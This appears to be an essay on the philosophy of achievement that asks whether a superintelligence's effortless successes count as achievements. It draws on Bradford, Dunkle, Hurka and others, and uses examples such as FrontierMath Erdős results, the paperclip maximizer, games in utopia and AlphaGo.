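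This makes the account attractive for machines, because the achiever doesn't have to feel any effort. Dunkle assumes for convenience that effort is a feeling, but he thinks his account also works with other measures, such as energy. If two runners who weigh 160 and 140 pounds finish a race in the same time, the heavier one presumably generates more power. If we measure effort by power, Bradford's account implies that the heavier runner did something more difficult. On Dunkle's account, the difficulty depends on how much power an average runner would need to match their time, so the two runners' own weights make no difference. If the competitors were machines, we could perhaps measure their effort in energy or computation.

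He also doesn't require an actual contest. A philosopher who writes a groundbreaking book on a new subject may not be competing with anyone, but we can still estimate from comparable books how much effort her book would have taken the average philosopher.

### Who are a superintelligence's competitors?

The main problem in applying the account to the easy proof is choosing the reference class. Suppose the proof takes the superintelligence 1 unit of effort. All the numbers are invented, and only comparisons within a row matter.

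| Competitors | T, effort for this theorem | A, effort for an average theorem | T ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mathematicians | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other superintelligences | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Identical copies | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Its own past self | 200 | 10 | 20 |

The superintelligence has achieved something extraordinary compared with human mathematicians, but something modest compared with other superintelligences, most of which are worse at mathematics in this example. If the other superintelligences were all better at mathematics, it might have achieved nothing.

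If the competitors are identical copies of the superintelligence, they need the same effort as it does, so the account gives much the same result as Bradford's. The easy proof isn't an achievement, but a proof that takes every copy unusual effort could be. This is awkward for Dunkle, who also describes an achievement as something that outdoes others, because any of the copies could have done just as well.

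The comparison with a past self comes from Dunkle's imagined case in which Usain Bolt breaks his own 100-metre record so often that all the other athletes give up the event. As Bolt keeps improving, comparing him with other runners becomes less relevant. In the end, whether his latest record is an achievement depends only on how much effort his earlier self would have needed to match it.

This gives the superintelligence credit for improving. If its earlier self would have needed 200 units for the theorem, the proof is a considerable achievement. But if it started out with its present abilities, comparing it with its past self is no different from comparing it with an identical copy, and the easy proof isn't an achievement. On the same reasoning, the maximizer's billionth galaxy may be no achievement if it is just like the others and the maximizer hasn't got any better at converting them.

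Dunkle's definition seems to favor human mathematicians as the comparison class, at least for the first superintelligence, because they are the ones who have been working on the theorem and he says he is comparing actual agents, living or historical. The Bolt case suggests the opposite. If other runners become irrelevant once Bolt is far enough ahead, human mathematicians should be irrelevant to a superintelligence from the start.

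Dunkle's discussion of the jazz guitarist Django Reinhardt, who lost the use of two fingers on one hand, suggests a compromise. Dunkle thinks we can compare Reinhardt's music directly with that of other guitarists, and that his injury doesn't make the music a greater achievement. But learning to play again with two fingers was a different activity from learning with four, so it needs a different reference class. Similarly, we might compare the machine's proof with human proofs, but compare its acquisition of mathematical ability only with that of other machines. The proof would then be a great achievement, but we would have to explain why the Bolt case doesn't apply.

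Dunkle could also accept several verdicts at once. When he asks whether a virtuoso's competitors are all professional violinists or only other virtuosi, he is inclined to say that there are several potential achievements. That may be harmless for describing the performance, but he is giving a theory of how much an achievement improves the achiever's life. If the proof is worth a great deal relative to one class and nothing relative to another, we still need to know how much better it makes the machine's life.

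### Should it matter who else exists?

Suppose that superintelligences in a distant galaxy routinely prove theorems like this one, and that we will never have contact with them. If they count as competitors, our superintelligence's proof may add much less value to its life than it would if that galaxy were empty, even though the machine and its work would be the same in both cases.

The superintelligence could also make its achievements greater by creating millions of bad mathematicians. Their average theorem would be trivial, so A would stay low, but T would be enormous because the famous theorem would be very hard for them. It is difficult to believe this would improve the machine's life.

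Dunkle accepts that what other people do can affect the value of an achievement. He thinks that if a large proportion of writers made writing painful by injecting themselves with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, a valuable achievement in writing would have to meet a higher standard. He compares this to baseball, where hitting a double is an achievement only because of arbitrary rules.

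Some achievements depend on other people. You can't come first in a race or break a record without a performance to beat. But suppose we found out that an unknown people had been climbing Everest for fun for thousands of years. The climbers in our history books wouldn't have been the first to reach the summit, but it isn't obvious that their climb would have been any less of an achievement.

Dunkle is inspired by Nietzsche, who wrote that a person's strength has a kind of measure in the opposition it needs. But even if we need opponents to measure strength, it doesn't follow that being strong consists in outdoing them. Similarly, a person's height doesn't depend on whether rulers exist, even if we need one to measure it.

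Von Kriegstein suggests another reason effortless success impresses us. It is usually a sign of great ability, and we may be admiring the ability rather than the achievement. He cites John Nicholls, who holds that people value effortless success in competitive settings but in other settings get more satisfaction from success that takes effort. If Nicholls is right, some of the appeal of Dunkle's account may come from thinking of achievements as contests. Mathematicians could admire the superintelligence's ability without believing that it had achieved anything. But this can't be von Kriegstein's whole view of effortless success, since he later counts Heifetz's performance as an achievement.

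### Comparing results instead of effort

We could also count the easy proof as an achievement by comparing how good the results are. Choi calls this the comparative value approach in *The Nature of Achievement* (*Philosophia*). A product can be an achievement if it is valuable in a relevant domain, such as art or historical research, and more valuable than most of what others have achieved or can achieve in that domain.

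Choi uses two discoveries to argue that difficulty for average people isn't important in itself. In one, Andrea, a researcher with average skills, misreads a word in an ancient document. The word is a typo, and her misreading happens to be what the author meant, which leads her to a lost book by the philosopher Diogenes. In the other, she finds a notebook of scribbles that her son has hidden. Most people would find either discovery very difficult, but only finding the book by Diogenes seems to be an achievement.

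Dunkle could reply that finding a child's notebook isn't the same kind of activity as historical research, so the two discoveries have different reference classes. But he would still have to explain why finding an extremely well-hidden notebook isn't a great achievement of its own kind. Choi also mentions the less ambitious response that difficulty is necessary but not sufficient for an achievement.

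On Choi's approach, the superintelligence's effort doesn't matter. A proof of the famous theorem is more valuable than most mathematical results, so it can be an achievement if mathematics is a relevant domain. The paperclips are less likely to be one, because it is hard to think of a domain in which they are valuable. But Choi leaves open which domains are relevant, and allows that a product worth little can still be an achievement if the activity that produced it is comparatively valuable. If manufacturing were a relevant domain, the skill of converting galaxies into paperclips might make the paperclips an achievement.

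An achievement is still compared with what others *can* achieve, as well as with what they have achieved. Once many superintelligences can prove equally valuable theorems, the famous proof may no longer be better than most of what others can do, even if none of them has ever tried to prove anything.

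## Could a superintelligence find or make tasks that are hard for it?

How easy a task is depends on both the task and who attempts it. A superintelligence that proves one famous theorem without effort may therefore still struggle to prove another.

### Tasks at the limit

Any finite agent has tasks it can't do. Suppose the longest proof a superintelligence can write has N symbols. There are only finitely many proofs of that length or less, but infinitely many theorems, so it can't prove most theorems, however large N is. The hardest theorems it can prove lie between those and trivial ones such as 2 + 2 = 4.

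If proving those takes a superintelligence great effort, the problem of effortless success concerns only its easy successes. Most of us tie our shoelaces without trying, and nobody concludes from this that humans are incapable of achievement. Bradford doesn't make this argument about machines, but it fits her account.

That argument has a gap, though. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers as easily as two-digit ones, and shows an error when the answer is too long for its display. No problem it can solve is hard for it. A superintelligence might likewise find every theorem either easy or impossible to prove. Its longest proofs might consist only of many easy steps, and Bradford gives no credit for easy work, however many hours it takes. Working at the limit of a capacity is enough for Hirji, but Bradford also requires the agent to strain in reaching that limit.

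The mathematical ability of today's AI systems, which are not superintelligences, seems to decline gradually as problems get harder rather than stop abruptly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A system gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In the official run, published on September 1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four systems solved none.

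Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also gave Astra extra attempts outside the official rules, most of them with a larger budget. Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

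Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. So Astra could solve some problems every time, others only sometimes and at greater expense, and most not at all. We would expect roughly the same pattern from a person working near the limit of their ability, although expense is not the same as effort, and nobody knows whether Astra feels effort.

The results probably understate what Astra could do in ordinary mathematical prose. An OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

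### An agent that keeps improving

The limit has also moved quickly. By October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. That count includes solutions by anyone and by any method, so it isn't a new score on the test. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, five years earlier an OpenAI model scored 55 percent on a set of grade-school problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60 percent.

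Some of the newest claims are still in doubt. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework underlying much of physics, is mathematically sound, but is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. Even without that proof, a problem at the limit of AI's ability one year can clearly be routine a few years later.

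An agent's past achievements still count after it improves. If a theorem was hard when the agent proved it, it doesn't matter that the agent would find it easy now. As long as the agent stays finite, there will be new theorems at the new limit of its ability.

But the faster an agent improves, the less time any task stays hard for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent finds only tasks in the top tenth of the difficulty range it can manage hard, and that this range doubles every year. Any given task is impossible until the range reaches it, then hard for about eight weeks, then easy. If the range doubles every day, the hard period lasts less than four hours, so a month-long project that starts out hard would be easy after the first morning.

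An efficient agent would also have little reason to begin during those four hours rather than wait until the afternoon, unless the delay did harm. The improvement itself might be hard, and could then be the agent's main achievement. But if each improvement made the next one easier, improving might not stay hard for long.

### Running out of worthwhile tasks

There are infinitely many theorems, but most interest no one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose only 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Within about two months, a quarter of the 68 had been solved.

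Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, asks whether we should expect to run out of contributions to make. A contribution, in his sense, is an achievement that makes the world better than it would otherwise have been. An entrepreneur whose yogurt becomes popular hasn't made a contribution if her customers would have been just as happy with another yogurt. Dietz thinks contributions are especially important to how well a life goes, and he gives three reasons why they might run out.

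The first is that somebody else would do the work anyway. In Dietz's example, the gods agree to let Sisyphus's boulder stay at the top of the hill, where it will become part of a temple, but they also send Heracles, who can push it up easily. Sisyphus can still push, but he no longer makes a difference. Dietz worries about humans whose work machines could do. The superintelligence is more like Heracles, and it has this problem only if others like it exist. If a thousand copies would have found the same proof within the hour, then finding it first contributes very little.

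People's lives might also become too good to improve much. Dietz points out that an extra $500 a year plausibly gives someone a lot more control over their life if they earn $500, but hardly any more if they earn $100,000. A superintelligence that ended poverty and disease would have used up its best opportunities to help.

Finally, some projects can be finished. Alexander the Great supposedly wept because he had no more worlds to conquer, and John Stuart Mill worried that composers would run out of beautiful melodies. Dietz suggests that science might be similar: the fundamental questions could all be answered or shown to be intractable, leaving only details. He admits this is more speculative than the other two reasons. But in mathematics, answers often raise new questions, and it isn't clear that a superintelligence would use up the interesting ones faster than it found more.

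If Dietz is right, a superintelligence might run out of worthwhile tasks long before it ran out of hard ones. It could still achieve things, since Bradford's definition of achievement doesn't require a valuable product. Dietz is also willing to grant that achievements without a valuable product still make a life somewhat better.

A superintelligence could try to make more opportunities for achievement. Sisyphus could tell Heracles to leave, and Alexander could have given back the lands he had conquered and started again, a suggestion Dietz takes from the philosopher Bernard Suits. A superintelligence could delete the famous proof and all memory of it, then look for it again.

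Dietz finds this futile, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why, because once Heracles has gone, the temple really does depend on Sisyphus. Dietz answers that we should judge a person's contributions by the difference their whole life makes. Sisyphus's life, including his decision to send Heracles away, leaves the world with one temple, and it would have had one anyway. By the same reasoning, deleting a proof and finding it again contributes nothing, because the world ends up with the proof it already had.

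This seems right about contributions. But finding the proof a second time could still be hard and take skill. Whether that is worth anything depends on whether obstacles we create ourselves can have value.

### Games in utopia

People set themselves unnecessary obstacles all the time, by playing games. Suits's book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a dialogue led by the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who would rather starve than stop playing. The philosopher Thomas Hurka explains its definition of a game in his half of *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas (2006). To play a game is to do all of the following:

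- aim at a goal that one could understand and reach without the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or standing on top of a mountain;
- follow rules that forbid the most efficient means to that goal, such as carrying the ball down the fairway by hand or taking a helicopter to the summit;
- accept those rules because they make the activity possible.

The last condition excludes a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. He uses an inefficient method, but he would rather not, so he isn't playing a game. Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles."

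Suits then imagines a utopia in which people get whatever they want instantly. In *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, Hurka (2019) lists a beautiful house, complete scientific understanding and an ideal sex partner among the things they can have by snapping their fingers. Suits thinks they would eventually go back to doing things the old way. They would build houses by carpentry because it takes skill, even though they could have the same houses instantly, and house-building would then be a game.

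Dunkle describes a similar world that Bradford uses to argue for the value of difficulty. In it, everything we could need is within reach or at the touch of a button, and there is a pill for boredom. Bradford thinks we would still introduce challenges into our lives. We wouldn't need them to get anything or to stay entertained, so she concludes that difficult activities must be worth choosing for their own sake.

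The argument is less convincing for a superintelligence than for us. It relies on what we would choose, and we are animals whose ancestors had to struggle for nearly everything. Perhaps we would take up carpentry out of habit, while a superintelligence without that history might be content to press the button. Neither choice would settle whether difficulty is valuable, but we can't assume that every intelligent agent in such a world would look for challenges.

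Games like those in Suits's utopia can replace the hard part of an achievement but not the contribution it makes. People there could play at being doctors, but their patients would have got better at the touch of a button anyway. Suits's character Skepticus objects that people like to do scientific research "to some purpose", and the grasshopper himself suggests that many people might come to doubt whether a life of games was worth living.

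A superintelligence would need better games than ours. Hurka notes that a good game can't be so difficult that nobody succeeds, but it has to be reasonably challenging, which is why rock, paper, scissors isn't a very good one. Chess might also be too easy to be a good game for a superintelligence. Gingerich (2018) argues in *Freedom and the Value of Games* that games are also valuable because they let players experience freedom, and mastery can remove that freedom as well as the challenge. Someone who knows checkers well enough makes the best move every time and has nothing left to decide. The obvious solution is to make the game harder by changing the rules, such as by using a larger board or allowing less time per move, and there is no reason to think that a superintelligence would run out of such changes.

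### Is needless difficulty worth anything?

If obstacles we choose for ourselves add value, it seems we could add value by making everything we do unpleasant. In the simplest version of Dunkle's capsaicin case, a single writer injects himself with capsaicin before starting an essay, so that writing it takes far more effort. If difficulty makes achievements more valuable, his essay is a greater achievement than it would have been without the injection, which is hard to believe.

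Dunkle reports two replies from Bradford. The first, which she also gives about the cancer researcher, is that achievement is only one good among others. The second is that needless difficulty usually makes people less competent. A writer in pain will probably write badly, and since competence is part of what makes achievements valuable, he may gain nothing overall.

Dunkle answers that some writers could write just as well in pain. For them, Bradford's account implies that the capsaicin adds value. Bradford could accept this and argue that we are reluctant to agree only because the injection is silly. But even if we ignore whether the injection was a good idea, the essay doesn't seem to be a greater achievement.

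On Dunkle's account, the writer's extra effort doesn't count, because the writer's competitors don't inject capsaicin. This gives the right answer about the essay, but it may also exclude handicaps that we want to count. Suppose a superintelligence decides to prove theorems using only a few of the methods it knows. The handicap adds nothing if the relevant activity is proving theorems, since competitors are free to use any method, but it may count for a great deal if the activity is proving theorems *under that restriction*. Dunkle lets the arbitrary rules of baseball count, but baseball has millions of players, and the superintelligence may be the only player of its game.

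It might be better to ask what the handicap demands of the agent. A chess master can make a game harder by playing blindfolded or drunk. Blindfold chess is more impressive than ordinary chess because the player has to keep the whole board in her head, which takes more of the ability that chess is about. Playing drunk impairs that ability without requiring more of it, so we may admire her for managing to win, but she hasn't played better chess.

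Capsaicin is more like the alcohol example, and carpentry is more like the blindfold. A superintelligence could make theorems hard again by switching off most of its processors, but that also looks like getting drunk. Hirji would presumably agree, since she thinks the songs Taylor writes with a concussion don't fully express Taylor's talent. It is harder to see what would be wrong with switching off the processors on Bradford's account, if the weakened machine made an intense effort and still worked competently.

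So a self-imposed handicap can plausibly create real value if overcoming it takes more skill. The superintelligence could get that value from a harder game, without making itself worse at playing.

### Who would choose a handicap?

The paperclip maximizer wouldn't choose to play a game for its own sake, because it always takes the most efficient means to its end, and the rules of a game forbid those means. It might play golf if somebody offered it a galaxy for breaking par. Hurka discusses a golfer who plays only for money, and agrees with Suits that the golfer is still playing golf, because he accepts the rules in order to play. But if the maximizer were offered the galaxy, following the rules would be the most efficient way to get it.

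The maximizer's work could still be hard. The last galaxies might be nearly out of reach, and converting them might take everything it had. It would then be like the farmer without a harvester, who works hard because he has no alternative. If it could build a machine that made the work easy, it would do so at once, even if nothing it did would ever be an achievement again.

A superintelligence that cared about achievement might choose not to build the machine. Hurka thinks this attitude would itself be valuable, because loving something good for what makes it good is a further good. So on his view, accepting a game's rules because they make it difficult adds value beyond that of the difficulty itself.

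A superintelligence that cared about achievement wouldn't have to do everything the hard way. If it also cared about people who were ill, it would use its quickest method to find a cure, and handicap itself only on problems that nobody was waiting for it to solve.

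## What does competence require?

As Dunkle explains, Bradford compares two treasure hunters. One follows a dowsing rod through a desert and finds buried gold by luck. The other finds treasure by searching records and digging carefully. If difficulty alone made achievements valuable, and the two worked equally hard, their achievements would be equally valuable. Bradford thinks they aren't, because only the careful searcher was competent.

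The dowser lacks knowledge, skill and a decent chance of success, and philosophers disagree about which of these achievement requires. A superintelligence would normally have all three, but a very high chance of success might make its tasks less difficult.

### Knowing what you are doing

Bradford holds that an agent causes a result competently if it has enough justified true beliefs about how its activity brings the result about. The dowser's most important belief, that the rod leads to treasure, is false.

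Competence comes in degrees, and von Kriegstein (2019), in *Succeeding Competently*, explains how Bradford measures them. A belief has more weight if it covers more of the causal chain. A driver's belief that moving his foot will press the pedal has less weight than his belief that it will make the car accelerate, which has less weight than his belief that what he is doing will get him to work. The degree of competence is then

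competence = weight of the justified true beliefs the agent has ÷ weight of all those it could have.

Dividing by what there is to know explains why competently tying one's shoes takes less knowledge than competently building a complicated machine.

In Bradford's example, Rudy is a good driver but thinks his car runs on AA batteries. Suppose the possible beliefs about driving to work have a total weight of 100, and beliefs about the engine account for 20. If Rudy knows everything else, his competence is 0.8, and learning how the engine works would raise it to 1. Von Kriegstein objects that this would make Rudy a better mechanic but not a better driver. Epoché Magazine's *How to Drive a Car* sides with Bradford. Knowing about engines might help if the car started making a strange noise, but it is harder to see how it would help on an ordinary trip.

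Rudy's friend Ben has the opposite problem. He knows everything about cars, driving and the route, but has never been in a car. On Bradford's measure he is perfectly competent, yet he may well crash while backing out of the driveway. Von Kriegstein concludes that no amount of this kind of knowledge guarantees competence. Bradford isn't fully committed to the measure, though, and von Kriegstein noted in his review that she considers using know-how or understanding instead.

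A superintelligence might score close to 1 on Bradford's measure, and human climbers close to 0, if the possible beliefs about climbing a mountain include everything a superintelligence could know, down to the structure of each rock. But much of its extra knowledge could be like knowledge of Rudy's engine and have no effect on how well it climbs.

Hurka (2024), in his Uehiro lectures on knowledge and achievement at Oxford, raises a different problem. An agent might understand each step they carry out but have no idea that the steps together will lead to the final result. On Bradford's account, the agent could still cause that result competently. Giving more weight to beliefs about the whole chain makes this less likely, but enough beliefs about the individual steps could still add up to competence.

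### Making success likely

In his 1993 book *Perfectionism*, Hurka proposed a simpler test, that achievers must have a justified belief that they will reach their goal. Von Kriegstein replies with the example of Karl, an excellent philosopher who thinks little of his own abilities. Karl goes to graduate school anyway, because he is rich and loves philosophy, and gets his PhD as one of the best students his program has had in years. His PhD is clearly an achievement, even though he never expected to get it.

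Hurka could answer that if Karl had believed he would succeed, his belief would have been justified. But Karl's cousin Carla, who is just as able, has had consistently negative feedback from senior philosophers. She wouldn't be justified in expecting to succeed, but her PhD would still be an achievement. Von Kriegstein thinks the test gets things backwards, because people's competence justifies the belief that they will succeed.

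In *Achievement and the Value of Knowledge*, Kim (2019) argues that achievement requires knowledge, drawing on the connections between achievement, credit and luck. The case of Karl and Carla isn't decisive against this view, because they know a lot about how to do philosophy even though they don't know that they will succeed.

Von Kriegstein holds that competence requires the agent's actions to make success likely, and the agent to perform them for that reason or at least know that they help. By "likely" he means that the agent would reach the goal in most nearby possible worlds in which it acted the same way. For example, Tony wants to save his friend's business, and happens to order ten thousand litres of beer from a brewery without knowing that it is his friend's. The order makes success likely, but saving the business isn't Tony's achievement.

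The agent doesn't have to be reliable in general. Ricky, a baseball pitcher who often fails under pressure, throws three excellent pitches at a crucial moment and strikes out the batter. Most of the time he would have thrown worse ones. But given the pitches he did throw, success was likely, so von Kriegstein counts the strikeout as an achievement.

A good plan can also lead to success by accident. Oliver wants to be a millionaire by the age of 24, and the pornography company he starts is on track to make him one. Then a new government bans the industry, Oliver's rich uncle dies of a heart attack on learning about the business, and Oliver inherits his money. Von Kriegstein asks whether the agent failed to foresee something that would have made the plan a bad one. If Oliver had foreseen the ban, he should have chosen another business. But if Rudy found out what was really under the hood, he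 would have no reason to drive differently.

### Competence has to explain success

Hurka's newer account also uses probabilities but doesn't require success to be likely. You pursue a goal competently if you choose an available means with the highest or nearly the highest chance of reaching it, and choose it because of that chance. In an example he adapts from Bradford, you are one of three favourites in an Olympic 100-metre final. Running your best race gives you only a 0.3 chance of winning, but nothing else would give you a better chance, and winning would surely be an achievement. Hurka adds that the chance must be above some minimum. Otherwise winning the lottery would be an achievement, since buying a ticket is the best way to win.

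This account seems to handle Karl and Carla, who can choose the best way to get a PhD without expecting it to work. But competence and success aren't enough for achievement. Suppose you want to impress either Jones or Brown. Your evidence suggests that talking to Jones about art is the best way to impress him, so you try it. Jones is unmoved, but your tone of voice happens to impress Brown. You chose good means, but you reached your goal only by luck.

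Hurka concludes that the features that make a pursuit competent must help explain why it succeeded. Talking about art was competent because it was likely to impress Jones, which has nothing to do with why Brown was impressed. Pritchard's *Achievements, Luck and Value* similarly contrasts an Olympic champion who beats a strong field with one who wins because injuries keep all her rivals from competing. The second may have trained just as well, but her training doesn't explain why she won.

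Hurka, too, sees an achievement as an organic unity, in which competence and success each have some value separately but more when they are connected. He is inclined to think that competence without success is better than success without competence.

Knowing something requires a justified, true belief, just as achieving something requires a competent, successful pursuit. But the explanations run in opposite directions. In an achievement, what makes the pursuit competent helps explain the change in the world, whereas in knowledge, what makes the belief true helps explain why it is justified. If you see a sheep in a field, for example, its presence explains why you have evidence that it is there. Morton (2011), in *Accomplishing Accomplishment*, had already described knowledge and accomplishment as duals.

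Some philosophers go further and treat knowledge as a kind of achievement, that of arriving at a true belief. Hurka objects that the most valuable knowledge is often easy to get. Anyone can learn a fundamental scientific law from a book, whereas finding out how many blades of grass a lawn had a hundred years ago would be immensely difficult. If he is right, the superintelligence's knowledge of the famous theorem could be very valuable even if proving it was no achievement.

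### Can achievements be lucky?

Dunkle thinks we needn't require competence at all. He agrees that the dowser's effort was worthless, but on his account the achiever's own effort never counts. If the gold was hard to find, finding it was a valuable achievement, however it happened.

Dunkle defends this with the case of Jack, an average baseball player who bats against a pitcher having an exceptional game. Jack misjudges where a curveball is heading and swings lower than he means to. The two mistakes cancel out, and he hits a game-winning home run. Dunkle thinks this is intuitively a highly valuable achievement, despite the luck.

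But Jack has some competence. He has practiced for years, and the instincts that get him his ordinary hits presumably brought the bat close to the ball. To take competence out of the case, we would have to suppose that he had never played before and swung with his eyes shut. He would then be much like Charlie, whose golf ball a bird dropped into the hole, and it is hard to believe his home run would be a great achievement. Yet an average player would need just as much effort to match it, so Dunkle's account seems to rank this home run equally with Jack's actual one. Achievements can involve a lot of luck and still require some competence.

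Dunkle's other example is more of a challenge. Jesuina is a competent treasure hunter looking for treasure in a region of the Pacific too large for even a moderately sized team to search in a lifetime. She uses the best research and techniques, and finds it. She was much more likely to fail, but her discovery is the kind of thing we call a great achievement. Dunkle accepts that Bradford can count Jesuina as competent, but argues that we shouldn't subtract anything from the value of her achievement for luck. The size of the region makes the discovery both impressive and lucky, so if we discounted the luck, finding treasure in a huge region might be worth no more than finding it in a small region by the same methods.

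Von Kriegstein's condition seems to exclude Jesuina, since nothing she did made success likely. He considers similar cases, such as getting into an academic program that chooses almost at random from many excellent applicants. One solution is to require lower odds of success for harder goals. Competently getting a hit in baseball might require success in only a third of nearby possible worlds, while getting to the ballpark on time might require it in 99.5 percent. He prefers to treat competence as a matter of degree, so that Jesuina's discovery involves little competence but its difficulty can make up for that.

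Hurka can include Jesuina if her chance of success was above his minimum. But no minimum separates her from every lottery winner, since her search and a ticket in a village raffle could each have had one chance in a thousand. A better test might be how much her skill improved the odds. If an untrained diver would have had one chance in ten million, Jesuina's research explains much of her success, whereas nothing a raffle player knows affects the draw.

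### If success is certain, is it still difficult?

A superintelligence might always know which plan was most likely to work, choose it for that reason, and succeed in the way it expected. It would then be more competent than any human on each of these accounts. But one reason to call a task difficult is that whoever attempts it will probably fail.

Let *q* be an agent's chance of success, given what it does. Von Kriegstein holds that competence comes in degrees, so we can treat *q* as a rough measure of it. If difficulty were the agent's own chance of failing, it would be 1 − *q*, so anything that increased competence would reduce difficulty by the same amount. The odds in this table are invented, except those for the Olympic final.

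| Success | Competence (*q*) | Difficulty (1 − *q*) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesuina's discovery | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Olympic final | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Task with even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The easy proof | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

If we add the scores for difficulty and competence, all successes are equally great. If we multiply them, the greatest achievements are the ones with even odds, and Jesuina's discovery is no better than the easy proof. Giving difficulty more weight makes the least likely successes the greatest achievements, and giving competence more weight favors sure things, such as tying one's shoelaces. None of these results is plausible, so we shouldn't use the same probability to measure both difficulty and competence.

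Von Kriegstein's earlier paper measures a task's difficulty by an average adult's odds rather than the agent's own, so a proof that is easy for the agent can score close to 1 on both competence and difficulty. Dunkle's measure of difficulty also leaves out the agent's own odds.

Bradford's two requirements are also compatible, since a task can be exhausting without being risky, like carrying furniture downstairs. The maximizer could know exactly how to convert its last galaxy and still need intense effort to do it. But an agent that fully understands a task will usually find the easiest way to do it, so we should expect very competent agents to strain less often.

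Hirji's account is similar. Tasks near the limit of an agent's ability are usually risky, but making success certain can also require ability near that limit. A surgeon who cuts the risk of an operation from one in ten to one in ten thousand may have done something much harder than one who accepts the original risk.

Hurka connects difficulty with complexity, partly because a complex plan can fail in more places. Suppose a plan has seven independent parts that must all succeed. An agent with a 90 percent chance at each part has about a 48 percent chance overall, whereas an agent with a 99.9 percent chance at each has over 99 percent. The plan is equally complex for both, but the many places where it could fail are a weaker reason to call it difficult for the second agent. Hurka also mentions the need to keep track of a complex plan and do everything in the right order, but a superintelligence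 would presumably find that easy too.

### Success through sub-agents

A superintelligence might leave most of the work to others. Suppose the maximizer sends a billion sub-agents to distant galaxies, where they have to solve problems without its help. If they are parts of the maximizer, like hands, their work is its work. But suppose they are separate agents that choose means for their own reasons.

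On Hurka's account, the maximizer can be competent without knowing how any particular galaxy becomes paperclips. It delegated because capable sub-agents were most likely to succeed, and the project succeeded because they were capable. But this standard of competence is very easy to meet. A mathematician who asks the superintelligence for a proof has also chosen the means most likely to succeed, and she succeeds because the machine is reliable. She has competently got the theorem proved, and without difficulty, but she hasn't proved it herself. Likewise, the maximizer's achievement would be getting the galaxies converted, and its difficulty would depend on how hard it was to build and organise the sub-agents.

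Dunkle mentions a human parallel, the art that Andy Warhol and Ai Weiwei delegated to assistants. He finds it at least imaginable that some delegated works are valuable achievements for the artist, even if managing the work took little effort. This is most plausible when the artist's decisions explain what is good about the work, and less plausible if the artist only told the assistants to make something good.

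Bradford's account may be too strict about delegation. The maximizer may know very little about how its sub-agents work, and each sub-agent may know only about its own task. If none of them has enough of the relevant beliefs, then none of them competently causes the final result, even if everything goes perfectly. We could treat the whole group as a single agent that has all of these beliefs, but then the achievement would be the group's.

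Hurka finds value in working with others towards a common goal, and thinks there may be more if you also influence what the others do. The maximizer would benefit as the organiser, and so would any sub-agents that shared its goal. A sub-agent that cared only about its own task would not gain this value, but its success would still count, because Hurka thinks reaching a smaller goal keeps its value even if the larger project fails.

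Sub-agents might also depart from the plan. Suppose the maximizer orders a method that would fail in one galaxy, and the sub-agent there ignores the order and finds another way. On von Kriegstein's condition, converting that galaxy isn't the maximizer's achievement, because it should have given a different order if it had foreseen the problem. But if its plan was to send capable sub-agents and let them deal with problems as they arose, it can still take some credit.

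We could estimate how much credit is due by asking how likely the project would have been to succeed with a less able maximizer or less able sub-agents. The odds here are invented.

| | Ordinary sub-agents | Brilliant sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximizer | 5% | 90% |
| Brilliant maximizer | 60% | 99% |

The maximizer's brilliance adds 55 percentage points to the chance of success when its sub-agents are ordinary, but only 9 when they are brilliant. In this example, the better the sub-agents are, the less of the success is due to the maximizer's own competence.

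Making a capable agent seems to be a separate achievement from what the agent goes on to do. The maximizer could argue that it deserves credit for whatever its sub-agents do, because it made them so capable. But by that reasoning, the maximizer's own designers would deserve the credit for everything it does, and a mathematician's teachers would deserve the credit for her theorems.

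## Can a machine achieve anything of value?

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol four games to one. In *Artificial achievements*, Kieval (2023) argues that this victory has the essential features of an achievement as Bradford defines it. He attributes the achievement directly to AlphaGo rather than to the people who built it, and stresses that such systems often succeed through novel and insightful processes that even their designers can't decipher.

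Bradford explains the value of achievements by the exercise of distinctively human capacities, and AlphaGo isn't human. So if Kieval is right, AlphaGo's victory might be a real achievement and still have no value as one. This would be awkward for Bradford, though not contradictory, because the features that make something an achievement are supposed to give it its essential value.

This section concerns only essential value. Sharadin (2023), in *Coopting Artificial Achievement*, expects a boom in machine achievements to greatly increase public value, which anyone can enjoy without leaving less for others. He may well be right, but an accurate prediction of a protein's structure would be just as useful if making it were not an achievement.

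### Effort without experience

AlphaGo's play was clearly a process with a product, either the win or the games themselves, which other players can study. It is less clear that the process was difficult. We have assumed so far that a machine can feel effort, but AlphaGo probably felt nothing. If effort is a feature of experience, as Dunkle takes Bradford to hold, then a system without experience makes no effort, however much it computes, and nothing it does is difficult for it.

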